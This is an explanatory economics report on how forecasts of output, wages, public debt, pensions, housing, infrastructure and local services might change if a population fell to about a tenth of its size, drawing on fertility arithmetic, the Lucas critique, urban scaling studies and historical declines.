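# Do social and economic predictions still hold after a large population decline?

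## What do predictions assume about population, and how large a decline is meant?

Population decline is a lasting fall in the number of people living in a country, a region or the whole world. Wars, famines and epidemics caused most of the declines that historians have studied. Today's declines, in Japan and a growing number of other countries, happen mainly because people have too few children to replace themselves. The United Nations expects the world population to start shrinking in the 2080s, and some economists expect it about thirty years sooner. Predictions about incomes, wages, cities and technology mostly rest on relationships that researchers observed while populations were large or growing, and these may not hold if the world population falls from eight billion to eight hundred million.

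### Where population enters a forecast

In 2020, for example, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research institute in Seattle, forecast how countries would rank by national income in 2100. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections* that the institute expected Nigeria to rise from 28th into the top ten, and Italy and Spain to fall from the top 15 to 25th and 28th.

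Part of population's role in such a ranking is explicit. A country's output is the product of five numbers: its population, the share of people who are of working age, the share of those who have jobs, the hours each of them works, and their output per hour. Some forecasters refine the head count. *Human capital growth persists with upcoming population decline*, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, converts each population into the number of people with the world-average skills of 2015 who could produce as much. That is still a count of workers, and anyone can change it to see how the result changes.

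Forecasts of the fifth number, output per hour, also contain an unstated assumption about population. A modeller looks at how output per hour rose in past decades alongside schooling, investment or the age of the workforce, and assumes the pattern will continue. The world's population roughly tripled between 1950 and 2020, which gave firms more customers and laboratories more potential recruits. Any effect this had on productivity is part of that pattern.

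Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott compared birth rates with later output across countries from 1950 to 2020. According to the NBER's summary, *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), one birth fewer per hundred people in 1950 went with output per worker about 26 per cent higher in 2020. They found no statistically significant relation between birth rates and total output, and suggest that scarce labour pushes firms to invent ways of doing without it. Within the range they studied, this is good news for ageing countries, but it would be misleading to extend the result to a tenfold fall in population. If total output really did not depend on births, a tenth of the people would still produce everything the world produces today, at ten times the output each. The researchers do not claim this, and their data could not support it, because no country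 they studied came near to losing nine-tenths of its people. The countries with few births could also sell to, and learn from, a world that was still growing.

### Lucas's argument, and where population differs

Economists have a standard warning about this kind of step. The American economist Robert Lucas set it out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976, and he aimed it at the large statistical models with which governments compared policies. Such a model has the form

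next period's economy = *F*(this period's economy, policy, *θ*, chance)

where *θ* stands for a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, for instance how much of an extra pound people spend. To judge a new policy, they keep *θ*, change the policy term and read off the result. The method works only if *θ* stays where it was when the policy changes. Lucas argued that it will not. The numbers in *θ* summarise what people chose to do, and people chose it in the light of the policies they expected.

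One of Lucas's cases is a tax credit for firms that buy new equipment. A firm that expects the credit to disappear next year will hurry to buy now, but earlier estimates had treated every tax change as permanent. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always temporary credit would stimulate investment about seven times as much as the standard method implied. When he assumed more mildly that the credit was off for five years on average and then on for one, the effect was still about 4.5 times as large as the standard method implied.

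His better-known case is inflation. In his model each seller sees the price of their own goods but not the general price level, so they take part of any price rise as a sign that their goods have become more valuable, and they produce more. Output then follows

output = normal output + *a* × (inflation − expected inflation)

While expected inflation holds steady, an economist looking at the data sees higher output whenever inflation is higher, and may conclude that a government can raise output by raising inflation. Once the government raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect the higher rate, the difference between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and the gain in output disappears.

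Lucas called his conclusion "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. A model can track an economy well from one year to the next and still be useless for questions about conditions outside the range of its past data. Similarly, a model that has closely followed Japan's slow population decline has been shown to work for small changes, but may not work for a large one.

Some of this applies directly to a fall in population, because people plan around population as they plan around taxes. A couple thinking of building a house in a village will ask who might buy it in thirty years. But much of what changes has nothing to do with anyone's plans. Lucas allowed in a footnote that his estimated numbers can also drift for other reasons, such as new technology changing what firms can produce. When population falls, these other reasons become the main concern. A village bus that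 needs thirty passengers a day to cover its costs will stop running when there are twelve, so the old relation between fares and bus services fails even if each of the twelve travels as often as before, pays the same fare and expects the same future.

Lucas also proposed a remedy, but it is less useful for large population declines. If governments follow clear and stable rules, economists can compare periods under different rules and estimate how *θ* changes between them. Governments have tried many tax rules, but very few societies have lost most of their people, and most of those kept poor records. The remaining option is to work out which relations depend on scale and why, and to check the reasoning against the few societies that did shrink.

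### Terms

In this report, a *large decline* means a fall to about a tenth of the former population, unless another figure is given. A town of 10,000 people, for example, would shrink to 1,000. The total amount of bread the town eats in a year is an *aggregate*, and that total divided by the number of residents is the amount *per head*. Aggregate and per-head amounts can move in opposite directions.

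*Returns to scale* describe how output changes when all inputs change in the same proportion. If a bakery doubles its ovens, flour and bakers and gets exactly twice the bread, returns are constant. If it gets more than twice the bread, they are increasing. A *fixed factor* is an input that does not shrink with the population, such as the farmland around the town. Each remaining resident now has ten times as much of it. A *fixed cost*, such as the repair bill for the town bridge, stays the same however many people share it, so each resident's share has gone up tenfold.

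The *division of labour* is the splitting of work among people who each specialise in one part of it, as in a restaurant where one cook makes only pastry. Specialists need enough customers, and the *population threshold* is the smallest local population that can support a given trade, service or industry. If a dentist needs 2,000 people within reach, the town loses its dentist when the population within reach falls below that number. In an *intensive contraction*, every activity shrinks, as when the supermarket stocks less and shuts earlier. In an *extensive contraction*, some activities disappear, as when the only piano tuner retires and nobody takes over.

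A *real wage* is what a wage can buy, so if someone's pay and all prices double, their real wage stays the same. *Coerced labour* is work that law, force or debt compels people to do, such as the work of a farmhand who may not leave until he has paid off the landowner. In an *idea-based growth model*, living standards rise because people discover ideas that everyone can use. If one baker works out a better recipe, a thousand others can follow it without using it up. *Labour-saving technology*, such as a self-service till, allows fewer workers to produce the same output.

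### How long does a tenfold fall take?

The *total fertility rate* is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. At a rate of 1.3, ten women would have thirteen children. Where mortality is low, a rate of about 2.1 keeps a population steady. The rate has to be above 2 because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can become mothers, as the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde explained to the journalist Derek Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. In AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, he puts the global figure closer to 2.2, because in poorer countries more young women die and some parents abort female fetuses.

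Divide a country's fertility rate by 2.1 and the result is the size of each generation relative to the one before. At 1.3 that is 0.62. Births fall tenfold after *n* generations, where 0.62 multiplied by itself *n* times gives 0.1, and in general

*n* = ln 10 ÷ ln(2.1 ÷ fertility rate)

With thirty years to a generation, the times come out as follows.

| Fertility rate | Each generation relative to the last | Generations until births fall tenfold | Years, to the nearest five |
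|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 14.9 | 450 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 6.8 | 205 |
| 1.3 | 0.62 | 4.8 | 145 |
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 4.1 | 125 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 3.1 | 95 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 2.1 | 65 |

Several countries already have fertility rates this low. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) lists Japan, Canada, Greece and Italy among the countries with sustained rates below 1.5, and puts South Korea, Singapore and China at or below 1. A tenfold fall in population takes three centuries less at a rate of 1.3 than at 1.8.

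The table counts births, and total population follows with a delay. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that a population keeps growing for 15 to 30 years after fertility drops below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still alive. Demographers call this momentum. Japan had about 2.1 million births in 1973 and fewer than 700,000 in 2024, yet its population is only about 4 per cent below its peak. The arithmetic also holds fertility constant for a century or more, though nobody knows whether it will stay constant. UN demographers expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000.

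### What the projections say

None of the main projections includes a tenfold fall in population this century. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The deepest fall it projects for a very large country is China's, which is 55 per cent, from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100 (AP, *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*, 2024).

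Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think the world's population will peak much earlier. Their model puts the peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to *新研究* ("New study", 2026) from the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News). Fernández-Villaverde says his scenario coincides with the UN's low-fertility one. The two economists split each country's fertility since 1950 into a part that moves with the rest of the world and a trend of its own. The national trend is falling in 219 of the 236 countries and territories in their data, and levelling off in none. They also think world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde has variously dated this to 2023, 2025 and 2026, and he concedes that poor African data could shift the date by a year or so. The United Nations put world fertility in 2024 at 2.3 births per woman, still just above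 replacement.

They expect fertility to stay near 1 child per woman in East Asia, settle around 1.2 in Latin America and hold at perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, with only very religious societies sustaining 1.8. By the table above, births would then fall tenfold in about a century in East Asia and in four and a half centuries in the most religious societies. They acknowledge that AI, or a change in who makes up the population, could alter all of this.

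Their more radical claim is that history offers no guide. Fernández-Villaverde opens his course on economic history by arguing that the past holds lessons for today's economy, but the paper makes population an exception: "we have never seen TFRs as low as today's" (TFR is the total fertility rate). This seems right about whether birth rates will recover. Earlier populations shrank because people died, while the coming decline, as Fernández-Villaverde (2026) writes in *The Luxury of Children*, follows from people's choices. But history may still show what happens to wages, trades or government once the people are gone. A village that has lost half its people has fewer workers for its fields, whether the cause was plague or low fertility. How much the cause of a decline matters for its consequences has to be worked out case by case.

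A decline of roughly this size appears only in projections that run past 2100. Geruso and Spears (2023) point out that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would cause the population to decline, and that the decline may be fast once it starts. In IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), the demographer Samir KC extends a standard set of scenarios to 2300. His central scenario assumes that fertility converges to 1.75 and ends with 4.2 billion people. Two others end with about 1 billion, an eighth of today's population, and a high-fertility scenario ends with more than 15 billion. An earlier study, summarised in Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, had a median of 7.5 billion for the same year. A tenfold fall is therefore a possibility worth reasoning about, but it is near the low end of published projections and is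 nobody's central forecast.

### Four ways in which declines differ

A world of 800 million people would have about as many people as the world did in the mid-eighteenth century. But that earlier population was young and growing, so its size alone is a poor guide to what a decline to 800 million would be like, which depends largely on how the population shrinks.

The most obvious difference is speed. A tenfold fall over 145 years means losing about 1.6 per cent a year, slowly enough for schools to merge and old houses to go unreplaced. The Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, killed a third or more of the population in under two years and left the survivors all the land and tools. The declines also differ in size, since a tenfold fall is more than three halvings in a row and the Black Death was at most one.

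Declines also differ in which ages they reduce. An epidemic kills people of all ages, and the survivors can have large families, whereas low fertility first reduces the number of children. At a steady 1.3 children per woman, 100 births in one generation become 38 two generations later, so there are about 2.6 people of grandparents' age for every grandchild, before allowing for deaths. In *Fertility, ageing and the demographic gap, and modes of labor mobility*, Pritchett expects the ratio of young to old in the countries where fertility fell early to reach levels "never before observed in human populations". Output per person then falls relative to output per worker, because a smaller share of people work.

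Last, a decline may affect one country or the whole world. A country that shrinks alone can still trade with and learn from the larger world around it. Japan can lose a dozen industries and import what they made, but not if a worldwide decline has ended those industries everywhere.

The table compares the main cases on these four features. Nobody took a census of England in 1348 or of Mexico in 1519, so the historical estimates are rough, and those for post-Roman Britain are little better than guesses.

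| Case | Speed | Size of the fall | Ages lost | Outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England after 1348 | Under two years, with later plagues keeping numbers low | A third to a half | All | Remained, though plague hit it too |
| Mexico after the Spanish conquest | About a century | Perhaps 80 to 90 per cent or more | All | Remained, and ruled the country |
| Britain after Roman rule | Decades to two centuries | Unknown, perhaps half | Unknown | Remained, with much less trade |
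| Japan since about 2010 | Under 1 per cent a year | About 4 per cent so far | The young | Remains, and is still growing |
| China to 2100, UN projection | About 75 years | 55 per cent | The young | Remains |
| Whole world at a fertility rate of 1.3 | About 145 years for births | 90 per cent | The young | None |

Only Mexico's population fell by close to a factor of ten. This happened under foreign conquest, so the effects of losing people are hard to separate from the effects of what the conquerors did. Japan's decline matches the one considered here in its cause and in the ages of its population, but it has been very small so far.

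## Would a tenth of the people have a tenth of the economy?

A tenth of the people would produce a tenth of the output, and each would be as well off as before, if all the inputs to production shrank in proportion to the population and returns to scale were constant. Neither condition is likely to hold in a large decline. Land does not shrink, the stock of machines and buildings shrinks only after a delay, and people may be less productive when there are fewer of them.

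### An illustration

Imagine a country with 1,000 workers who each produce 100 units a year, so that total output is 100,000. Assume for now that everyone works, which makes output per worker the same as output per head. Output follows a formula that economists often use:

output = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *T*^0.1 × *L*^0.6

Here *K* is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles), *T* is land, *L* is labour and *A* is productivity (how much people get out of given inputs). The three powers add up to 1, so returns to scale are constant. In competitive markets each power is also that input's share of income, so owners of capital receive 30 per cent, landowners 10 per cent and workers 60 per cent.

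If the number of workers dropped to 100 and nothing else changed, output would fall to 0.1^0.6, or 25 per cent, of what it was. Each worker would then produce 251 units, because each would have ten times as much land and equipment.

This gain is too generous, and most of it is temporary. The formula lets a worker make use of any amount of equipment, but a driver with ten buses can still drive only one. And the equipment no longer pays. Its owners still receive 30 per cent of output, but output is a quarter of its old size, so each machine earns a quarter of what it did and few owners will replace one that wears out. Suppose they let capital run down until each worker has as much as before. Output is then 0.1^0.9, or 12.6 per cent, of its old level, and each worker produces 126 units. The 26 per cent that remains of the gain comes entirely from having more land each. (Owners would in fact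 stop a little earlier, since each machine now earns 26 per cent more than it did at the start. If they keep enough capital to bring the return back to its old level, output per worker settles at 139.)

Finally, if productivity is proportional to population to the power 0.15, a tenfold fall in population lowers productivity by 29 per cent, and each worker produces 89 units.

| Situation | Total output | Output per worker |
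|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 100,000 | 100 |
| A tenth of the workers, with the old capital and land | 25,100 | 251 |
| Capital has fallen to a tenth as well | 12,600 | 126 |
| Productivity has also fallen by 29 per cent | 8,900 | 89 |

Once capital has adjusted, a tenth is a fair first guess for total output. But the people who remain would be richer than their ancestors if output were 12.6 per cent of its earlier level and poorer if it were 8.9 per cent, even though both figures are close to a tenth.

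### When does output per head rise?

Call the 0.15 in the last step the scale effect. After a tenfold fall, and once each worker has as much capital as before,

new output per head ÷ old output per head = 10^(land's share − scale effect)

With a land share of 0.10 and a scale effect of 0.15, output per head falls to 10^−0.05, or 0.89, times its earlier level. Output per head rises if land's share is larger than the scale effect and falls if it is smaller.

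Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, derived the same rule from a more general model and estimated the quantities in it. They replaced land with all natural resources that earn an income, including farmland, timber, minerals and fuels. These account for less than 5 per cent of world income (about 3 per cent in 2019), and the share has shown no trend in fifty years, although the world's population doubled in that time. They took a scale effect of 0.2 to 0.5 from studies of how discovery depends on the number of people looking for ideas. They conclude that a slightly larger population would be slightly richer per head in the long run.

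They make this claim only about small changes, at population sizes near those of the recent past. If the rule also held for a tenfold fall in population, a share of 0.03 and a scale effect of 0.3 would leave output per head at 54 per cent of its old level. The table shows output per head after such a fall, as a percentage of its old level, for several combinations of share and scale effect.

| Natural resources' share of income | No scale effect | Scale effect 0.05 | Scale effect 0.15 | Scale effect 0.30 |
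|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 107 | 95 | 76 | 54 |
| 0.10 | 126 | 112 | 89 | 63 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 178 | 141 | 100 |

The bottom row is plausible. In a preliminary conference paper, *How Relevant is Malthus for Economic Development Today?*, Weil and Wilde found that natural resources account for about 30 per cent of income in many developing countries, where much of the population farms or the economy depends on oil and minerals.

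Weil and Wilde also looked at how easily extra land can replace missing labour and capital, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The illustration uses an elasticity of 1. At a lower elasticity, extra land soon becomes useless because nobody is there to work it. At a higher one, people can switch to activities that need much land and little labour, such as ranching. Their estimates point to about 2, and at that value a country with a resource share of 30 per cent would be 26 per cent richer per head with half as many people. They note that this gain is small compared with the income gap between rich and poor countries, which is more than twentyfold.

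The elasticity matters much more for a tenfold fall in population. With a land share of 10 per cent, their formula gives a gain from extra land of 10 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, 26 per cent at 1 and 48 per cent at 2. A gain of 48 per cent would reverse the result of the illustration, leaving each worker with 105 units instead of 89. The result from Eden and Kuruc's world figures is harder to reverse. With a resource share of 3 per cent, even an elasticity of 2 yields a gain of only 13 per cent, while a scale effect of 0.3 halves productivity.

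The effect also depends on whether other countries shrink. Weil and Wilde think Nigeria would pump about as much oil with half its population, so each Nigerian would have twice the oil income. But if the whole world had shrunk, there would be far fewer foreigners to buy the oil, and its price would probably fall.

The countries that are already shrinking can't settle the question, so evidence on the scale effect has to come from elsewhere. Japan's working-age population has fallen by about 17 per cent since 1995, according to *How an Economy Shrinks in Space* (Ogawa and Mori, 2026). In the illustration, a fall of that size raises output per worker by 1.9 per cent if there is no scale effect and lowers it by 0.9 per cent if the scale effect is 0.15. Nobody could separate such a small difference over thirty years from the effects of everything else that happened to Japan's economy.

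### Where could a scale effect come from?

Some of it would come from fixed costs and the division of labour, and some from the slower discovery of ideas. Another possible source is contact between people. Much of a worker's productivity comes from others, who may pass on a tip about a job or a supplier, or recognise a fault they have seen before.

A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, so if the population falls to a tenth, from a thousand to a hundred, the number of possible pairs falls to about a hundredth, from 499,500 to 4,950. A large decline would be ruinous if output depended on possible pairs, but nobody in a city of a million knows more than a tiny fraction of the other residents, and most people who move to a small town still find friends and colleagues there.

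Phone records give an idea of how much contact people lose in a smaller population. *The scaling of human interactions with city size* (Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2012) used 15 months of mobile phone calls in Portugal and counted two people as contacts if each had called the other. The total number of contacts in a city rose with its population to the power 1.12, so contacts per person rose with the power 0.12. A resident of a city a tenth the size therefore had about 24 per cent fewer contacts. (The paper puts the gain at 12 per cent for each doubling of population, but its exponent implies about 9.) The chance that two of someone's contacts also knew each other was about a quarter in small and large places, so people seem to form equally close-knit circles in both. In a simulation on the same network, the speed at which news spread rose with city population to the power 0.11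 to 0.15.

These powers are close to the 0.15 in the illustration. Some researchers think this is because output per head is proportional to contacts per head. *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data* (Alencar, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 3.1 billion call records from the hundred largest cities in Brazil. Contacts, trips across town and economic output all rose faster than population. The study leaves open whether contacts raise output or output raises contacts. It could well be the second, since people in richer cities have more reason to make calls and more money to pay for them.

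### Do small cities show what a shrinking one would be like?

Research on urban scaling compares cities of different sizes and fits the relation

quantity = constant × population^*β*

If *β* is 1, the quantity per head is the same in every city. Larger cities have more per head if *β* is above 1 and less if it is below 1. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) made the approach famous by reporting similar exponents in several countries.

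| Quantity | Cities compared | Exponent *β* | Amount per head in a city a tenth the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output | China, 2002 | 1.15 | 71% |
| Economic output | European Union, 1999–2003 | 1.26 | 55% |
| Total wages | United States, 2002 | 1.12 | 76% |
| Serious crimes | United States, 2003 | 1.16 | 69% |
| Household electricity use | Germany, 2002 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Length of electrical cable | Germany, 2002 | 0.87 | 135% |
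| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 148% |

A later review, *Mathematical models to explain the origin of urban scaling laws* (2021), gives typical exponents of 1.15 for economic and social quantities and 0.85 for infrastructure. If the same exponents applied to a country reduced to a tenth of its population, each person would produce 29 per cent less and need 41 per cent more road and cable.

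The exponents are less stable than they appear in the table. Bettencourt and colleagues found an exponent of 1.13 for output in 37 German cities, but according to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), output in German administrative units is compatible with an exponent of 1, which would mean no scale effect. The estimates depend a good deal on where a city's boundary is drawn. *Association between population distribution and urban GDP scaling* (Ribeiro, Oehlers and colleagues, 2021) used consistent definitions for almost 5,000 cities in 96 countries and found increasing returns in the vast majority of countries, though the effect was weaker in countries with fewer small cities and more metropolises.

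A more basic objection is that a comparison between cities may not predict how any one of them changes. Depersin and Barthelemy (2017), in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities*, tracked the hours that drivers lost to traffic jams in 101 American cities from 1982 to 2014. Pooling all cities and years gave an exponent of 1.36. But only about a third of the cities followed a single power law of their own, and for these the average exponent was 2.46. In around 40 per cent of the cities, the trend changed abruptly at some point. In Akron the delay per driver levelled off, and in Albuquerque it fell while the number of drivers kept rising. A city's delays depend on its history as well as its size, so one city may be a poor guide to another with the same population, as with central Paris in 1840 and Phoenix in 1990, which each had about a million people.

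*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) extends the objection to wages. Across 363 American urban areas the exponent stayed near 1.13 from 1969 to 2015, but within individual cities it averaged between 4 and 5. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the exponents within cities mostly reflect inflation and technical progress over time. Suppose a city grows by 20 per cent while inflation and technical progress double everyone's pay. Total wages are then 2.4 times as high, which gives an exponent of 4.8, though the extra people may have contributed nothing. Luís Bettencourt has made a similar point in reply to such results. The exponents within cities are therefore no better a guide to decline than the ones they are meant to replace. Depersin and Barthelemy's conclusion about history still holds, but all their cities were gaining drivers, so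 they have no direct evidence on shrinking either. For small places, it is uncertain even whether wages change faster or slower than population. *Scaling trajectories of cities*, a study of Sweden, found that wages rose faster than population as cities grew, but the result was not robust in labour markets with fewer than 75,000 inhabitants.

Even a reliable exponent for cities can't be applied directly to a whole country, because a country can shrink without all its cities shrinking. If ten cities of a million people each shrank to 100,000, an exponent of 1.15 predicts that output per person would fall by 29 per cent. If the remaining people all moved to one city of a million, it predicts no fall in output per person. Japan's population is becoming somewhat more concentrated in this way. Ogawa and Mori report that the net number of people in their twenties moving to the Tokyo area each year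 rose from about 62,000 in 2010 to over 110,000 by 2023–25, while the country was losing people and its smaller cities were losing whole industries.

Some scale effect seems likely, since many separate comparisons find one. But 0.15 is better treated as an upper guess for the effect of city size alone, because large cities also attract skilled people and well-paid industries, and not all of these would become less productive if their city were smaller.

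### Debts

Everything in the illustration so far could adjust to the smaller population, but some things people inherit do not. Public debt is the simplest example because it is a fixed sum of money.

Suppose the government of the imaginary country owes 100,000 units, which is 100 per cent of output. If the number of workers falls to a tenth and capital adjusts, output falls to 12,600. The debt is then about 790 per cent of output, and each worker's share of it rises from 100 units to 1,000. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, interest payments rise from 2 per cent of output to 16 per cent.

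This is a fair picture of a sudden fall in population. In a slow decline, governments have time to repay their debt, and output per worker normally grows in the meantime. At a fertility rate of 1.3, the population shrinks by about 1.6 per cent a year, which takes about 1.4 percentage points off the growth of total output. If output per worker grows by 1.5 per cent a year for other reasons, total output barely grows. A government that pays 2 per cent interest and wants to hold its debt at 100 per cent of output then needs a yearly surplus, before interest, of about 2 per cent of output. With a stable population it would need only 0.5 per cent. The difference is unpleasant but manageable, provided productivity keeps growing.

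Countries with shrinking workforces have already seen part of this. *The Implications of a Declining Labor Force* (Kenny and Yang, 2024) compared rich countries before and after their population aged 15 to 65 began to fall. Growth in total output dropped from 2.9 to 1.4 per cent a year. Government revenue as a share of output went from rising by 0.5 per cent a year to falling by 0.5 per cent a year, while spending as a share of output rose a little faster than before. Governments also borrowed more cheaply. Yields on ten-year government bonds were 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points lower in years of decline, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same year. In upper-middle-income countries, revenue rose faster after the decline began, so a shrinking workforce does not always weaken revenue.

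The burden of the debt also depends on who holds it. If citizens own the government's bonds, each survivor has inherited ten times the bonds along with ten times the debt. The debt doesn't make the country as a whole poorer, but the government has to tax workers heavily to pay bondholders, who are likely to be old. If foreigners own the bonds, the whole payment is a loss to the country.

### Pensions, and the difference between age and size

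In a pay-as-you-go pension scheme, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. For the scheme to balance,

contribution rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

The number of people does not appear in this formula. A country with 1,000 workers and 440 pensioners needs the same contribution rate as one with 100 workers and 44 pensioners. The rate rises while the population is shrinking because the number of pensioners per worker rises.

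The next table compares populations that have stayed level, or grown or shrunk at a steady pace, for a long time. In this simplified comparison, everyone works from age 20 to 65, then draws a pension of half the average wage until dying at 85.

| Population | Pensioners per 100 workers | Children per 100 workers | Workers as a share of all people | Contribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing 1% a year | 32 | 61 | 52% | 16% |
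| Steady | 44 | 44 | 53% | 22% |
| Shrinking 1.6% a year | 73 | 26 | 50% | 37% |

A pension scheme that needed 16 per cent of wages when the population was growing needs 37 per cent when it is shrinking. But the share of people who work hardly changes, because there are fewer children, and output per head is only about 5 per cent lower than in a steady population. The problem is mostly who pays. Parents pay much of the cost of children directly, whereas the government pays pensions from the public budget, so it can be in serious trouble even when workers support hardly more dependants than before.

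This burden would also end if the population stopped declining. Eden and Kuruc point out that the ratios between children, workers and old people in a stable population do not depend on its size. If fertility returned to replacement, the contribution rate would be back at 22 per cent after a lifetime or so, whether the population had settled at eight billion or 800 million. Any effect of population size on productivity would remain.

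Most measurements from present-day countries mix the effects of an ageing workforce with those of a smaller one. In Kenny and Yang's before-and-after comparison, growth in output per head slowed from 1.9 to 1.5 per cent a year, much less than growth in total output. When they averaged over all rich countries and years, output per head grew slightly faster where the workforce was shrinking, at 1.7 per cent a year against 1.3. Neither comparison separates the two effects. Both cover the early stage of decline, when the workforce has already aged but has barely shrunk, so they are better evidence about ageing than about a large decline.

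### Houses, pipes and cables

Detroit's population fell from about 1.85 million in 1950 to 950,000 in 2000. The city lost people in every decade of that period, as did seven others of the fifteen largest American cities of 1950. Glaeser and Gyourko (2005) argue in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* that cities decline differently from how they grow, because houses can be built in months but last for decades. When more people want to live in a city, builders add houses and prices stay close to the cost of construction. When fewer people do, the houses remain, and prices have to fall until someone is willing to live in them.

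They tested this on 321 American cities between 1970 and 2000. In shrinking cities, real house prices fell by 1.8 per cent for each additional 1 per cent of population lost over a decade, while in growing cities prices rose by only 0.23 per cent for each additional 1 per cent gained. In 1980 nearly 60 per cent of the single-family homes they studied in the Northeast and Midwest were worth less than they would have cost to build. The share was two-thirds or more in Flint and Gary, two old manufacturing towns.

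The figure of 1.8 also cannot hold for a large decline. If the population fell by 90 per cent, it would imply a 162 per cent fall in house prices, but prices cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. Long before the population had fallen that far, many houses would be worth nothing and their owners would abandon them.

Cheap houses help tenants but hurt owners, especially families whose savings are in their home. They also slow a city's decline, because some people stay or move in for the low prices. Glaeser and Gyourko found that the share of graduates fell in the cities that lost the most people. They attribute this to cheap housing, which matters more to people with weak ties to the labour market. But Detroit shrank while the country around it grew. If a whole country shrinks, houses become cheap in its successful cities too, and people may have less reason to stay in the declining ones.

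A half-used water main costs the remaining residents much more than an empty house does. Suppose 80 per cent of the cost of supplying water is fixed and each household pays 100 a year. If nine-tenths of the households leave and the network stays as it is, each remaining household has to pay 820. If the utility could shrink the network to the normal size for the smaller population, the bill would be about 133, assuming that network size scales with population to the typical power of 0.85.

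Most of the difference between 133 and 820 depends on where the remaining people live. The utility can close almost nothing if they are spread evenly over the old town, with one occupied house in ten on every street, but if they gather in a few districts, it can shut off the rest. Electricity cables, sewers and roads have the same problem. The illustration left out this problem by letting capital fall to a tenth, as if owners could shrink every network in proportion to the population.

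## Which jobs and services disappear when a market shrinks?

A water company that loses nine-tenths of its customers still has to supply the rest, but a cinema, law firm or maternity ward can close. A large population decline therefore changes what people can buy and which jobs they can do, and output per head may not show these changes.

### Why specialists need customers

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the size of the market limits the division of labour. People produce more when each concentrates on one task, but nobody can live from a single task unless enough others buy the result. A nail-maker in the remote Highlands of Scotland, for example, could make 300,000 nails a year, but his neighbours would not buy even 1,000 a year, which is one day's work. The trade therefore does not exist there. For the same reason, a country carpenter also makes wheels, ploughs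 and carts.

The size of a market depends on transport as well as population. Smith noted that a ship with six or eight men could carry 200 tons of goods from Edinburgh to London in about the time a wagon with two men and eight horses took to carry four tons. A nail-maker who can ship to ten times as many places can lose nine-tenths of the customers in each and still have as many customers as before.

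The American economist George Stigler applied the argument to whole industries in *The Division of Labor Is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951). A firm has many functions, such as making parts, maintaining machines and finding buyers, and some are much cheaper on a large scale. While an industry is small, each firm has to do everything itself, because no single function provides enough work for a separate business. As the industry grows, specialists take over some of the functions. In the Birmingham gun trade of 1860, for example, a master gun-maker seldom had a workshop and bought barrels, locks and triggers from separate firms. Stigler expected that in a declining industry, specialist suppliers would close and the surviving firms would take their work back.

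Counting the industries a city loses can overstate the loss of goods and services. Suppose ten printers in a city share one bookbinder. If nine of the printers close, the binder closes too, and the last printer starts binding its own books. A census would show that the city has lost its bookbinding industry, but it still has bound books, though they probably cost more or fall apart sooner.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy doubted that market size is usually what limits specialisation. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) they pointed out that a large city has many specialists who all do much the same work, such as paediatricians. If the size of the market were the limit, these doctors would have divided the field further, until each had a speciality of their own. Becker and Murphy thought that coordination costs stop them. People who each do one part of a job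 have to communicate, wait for one another and trust one another, and this becomes harder as their number grows. In their model

output per worker = *B*(knowledge, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

where *n* is the number of people who share a job, *B* is the benefit of specialising and *C* is the cost of coordination. The best *n* is the point at which one more person would add as much to the cost as to the benefit. Greater knowledge makes specialising more worthwhile, so the best *n* rises as people learn more.

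Suppose the best team size *n* in some trade is 50. A city with 1,000 people in the trade has twenty such teams. After a tenfold fall it has two, and their members are as specialised as before. A city with 200 people in the trade starts with four teams and ends with 20 people, too few for a full team, so they divide the work less finely. If Becker and Murphy are right, a large decline does little harm to specialisation in big cities and common trades. Smith's limit, the size of the market, still applies in small places and rare trades.

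### How many residents does a business need?

The population threshold of a business follows from a simple division:

threshold = yearly fixed cost ÷ yearly profit per resident before fixed cost

Suppose a cinema costs 60,000 a year to run, however many people come. If the average resident buys two and a half tickets a year and the cinema keeps 8 from each ticket, it earns 20 per resident, so it needs 3,000 residents to cover its costs. In a town of 10,000, it earns 200,000 and does well. If the town shrinks to 1,000, the cinema earns 20,000 and could survive only by getting three times as much from each resident.

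Higher incomes do little to reduce the number of residents a service needs to stay open when most of its fixed costs are wages. If everyone's income doubles, residents may spend twice as much on films, but the cinema's projectionist and manager will expect twice the pay.

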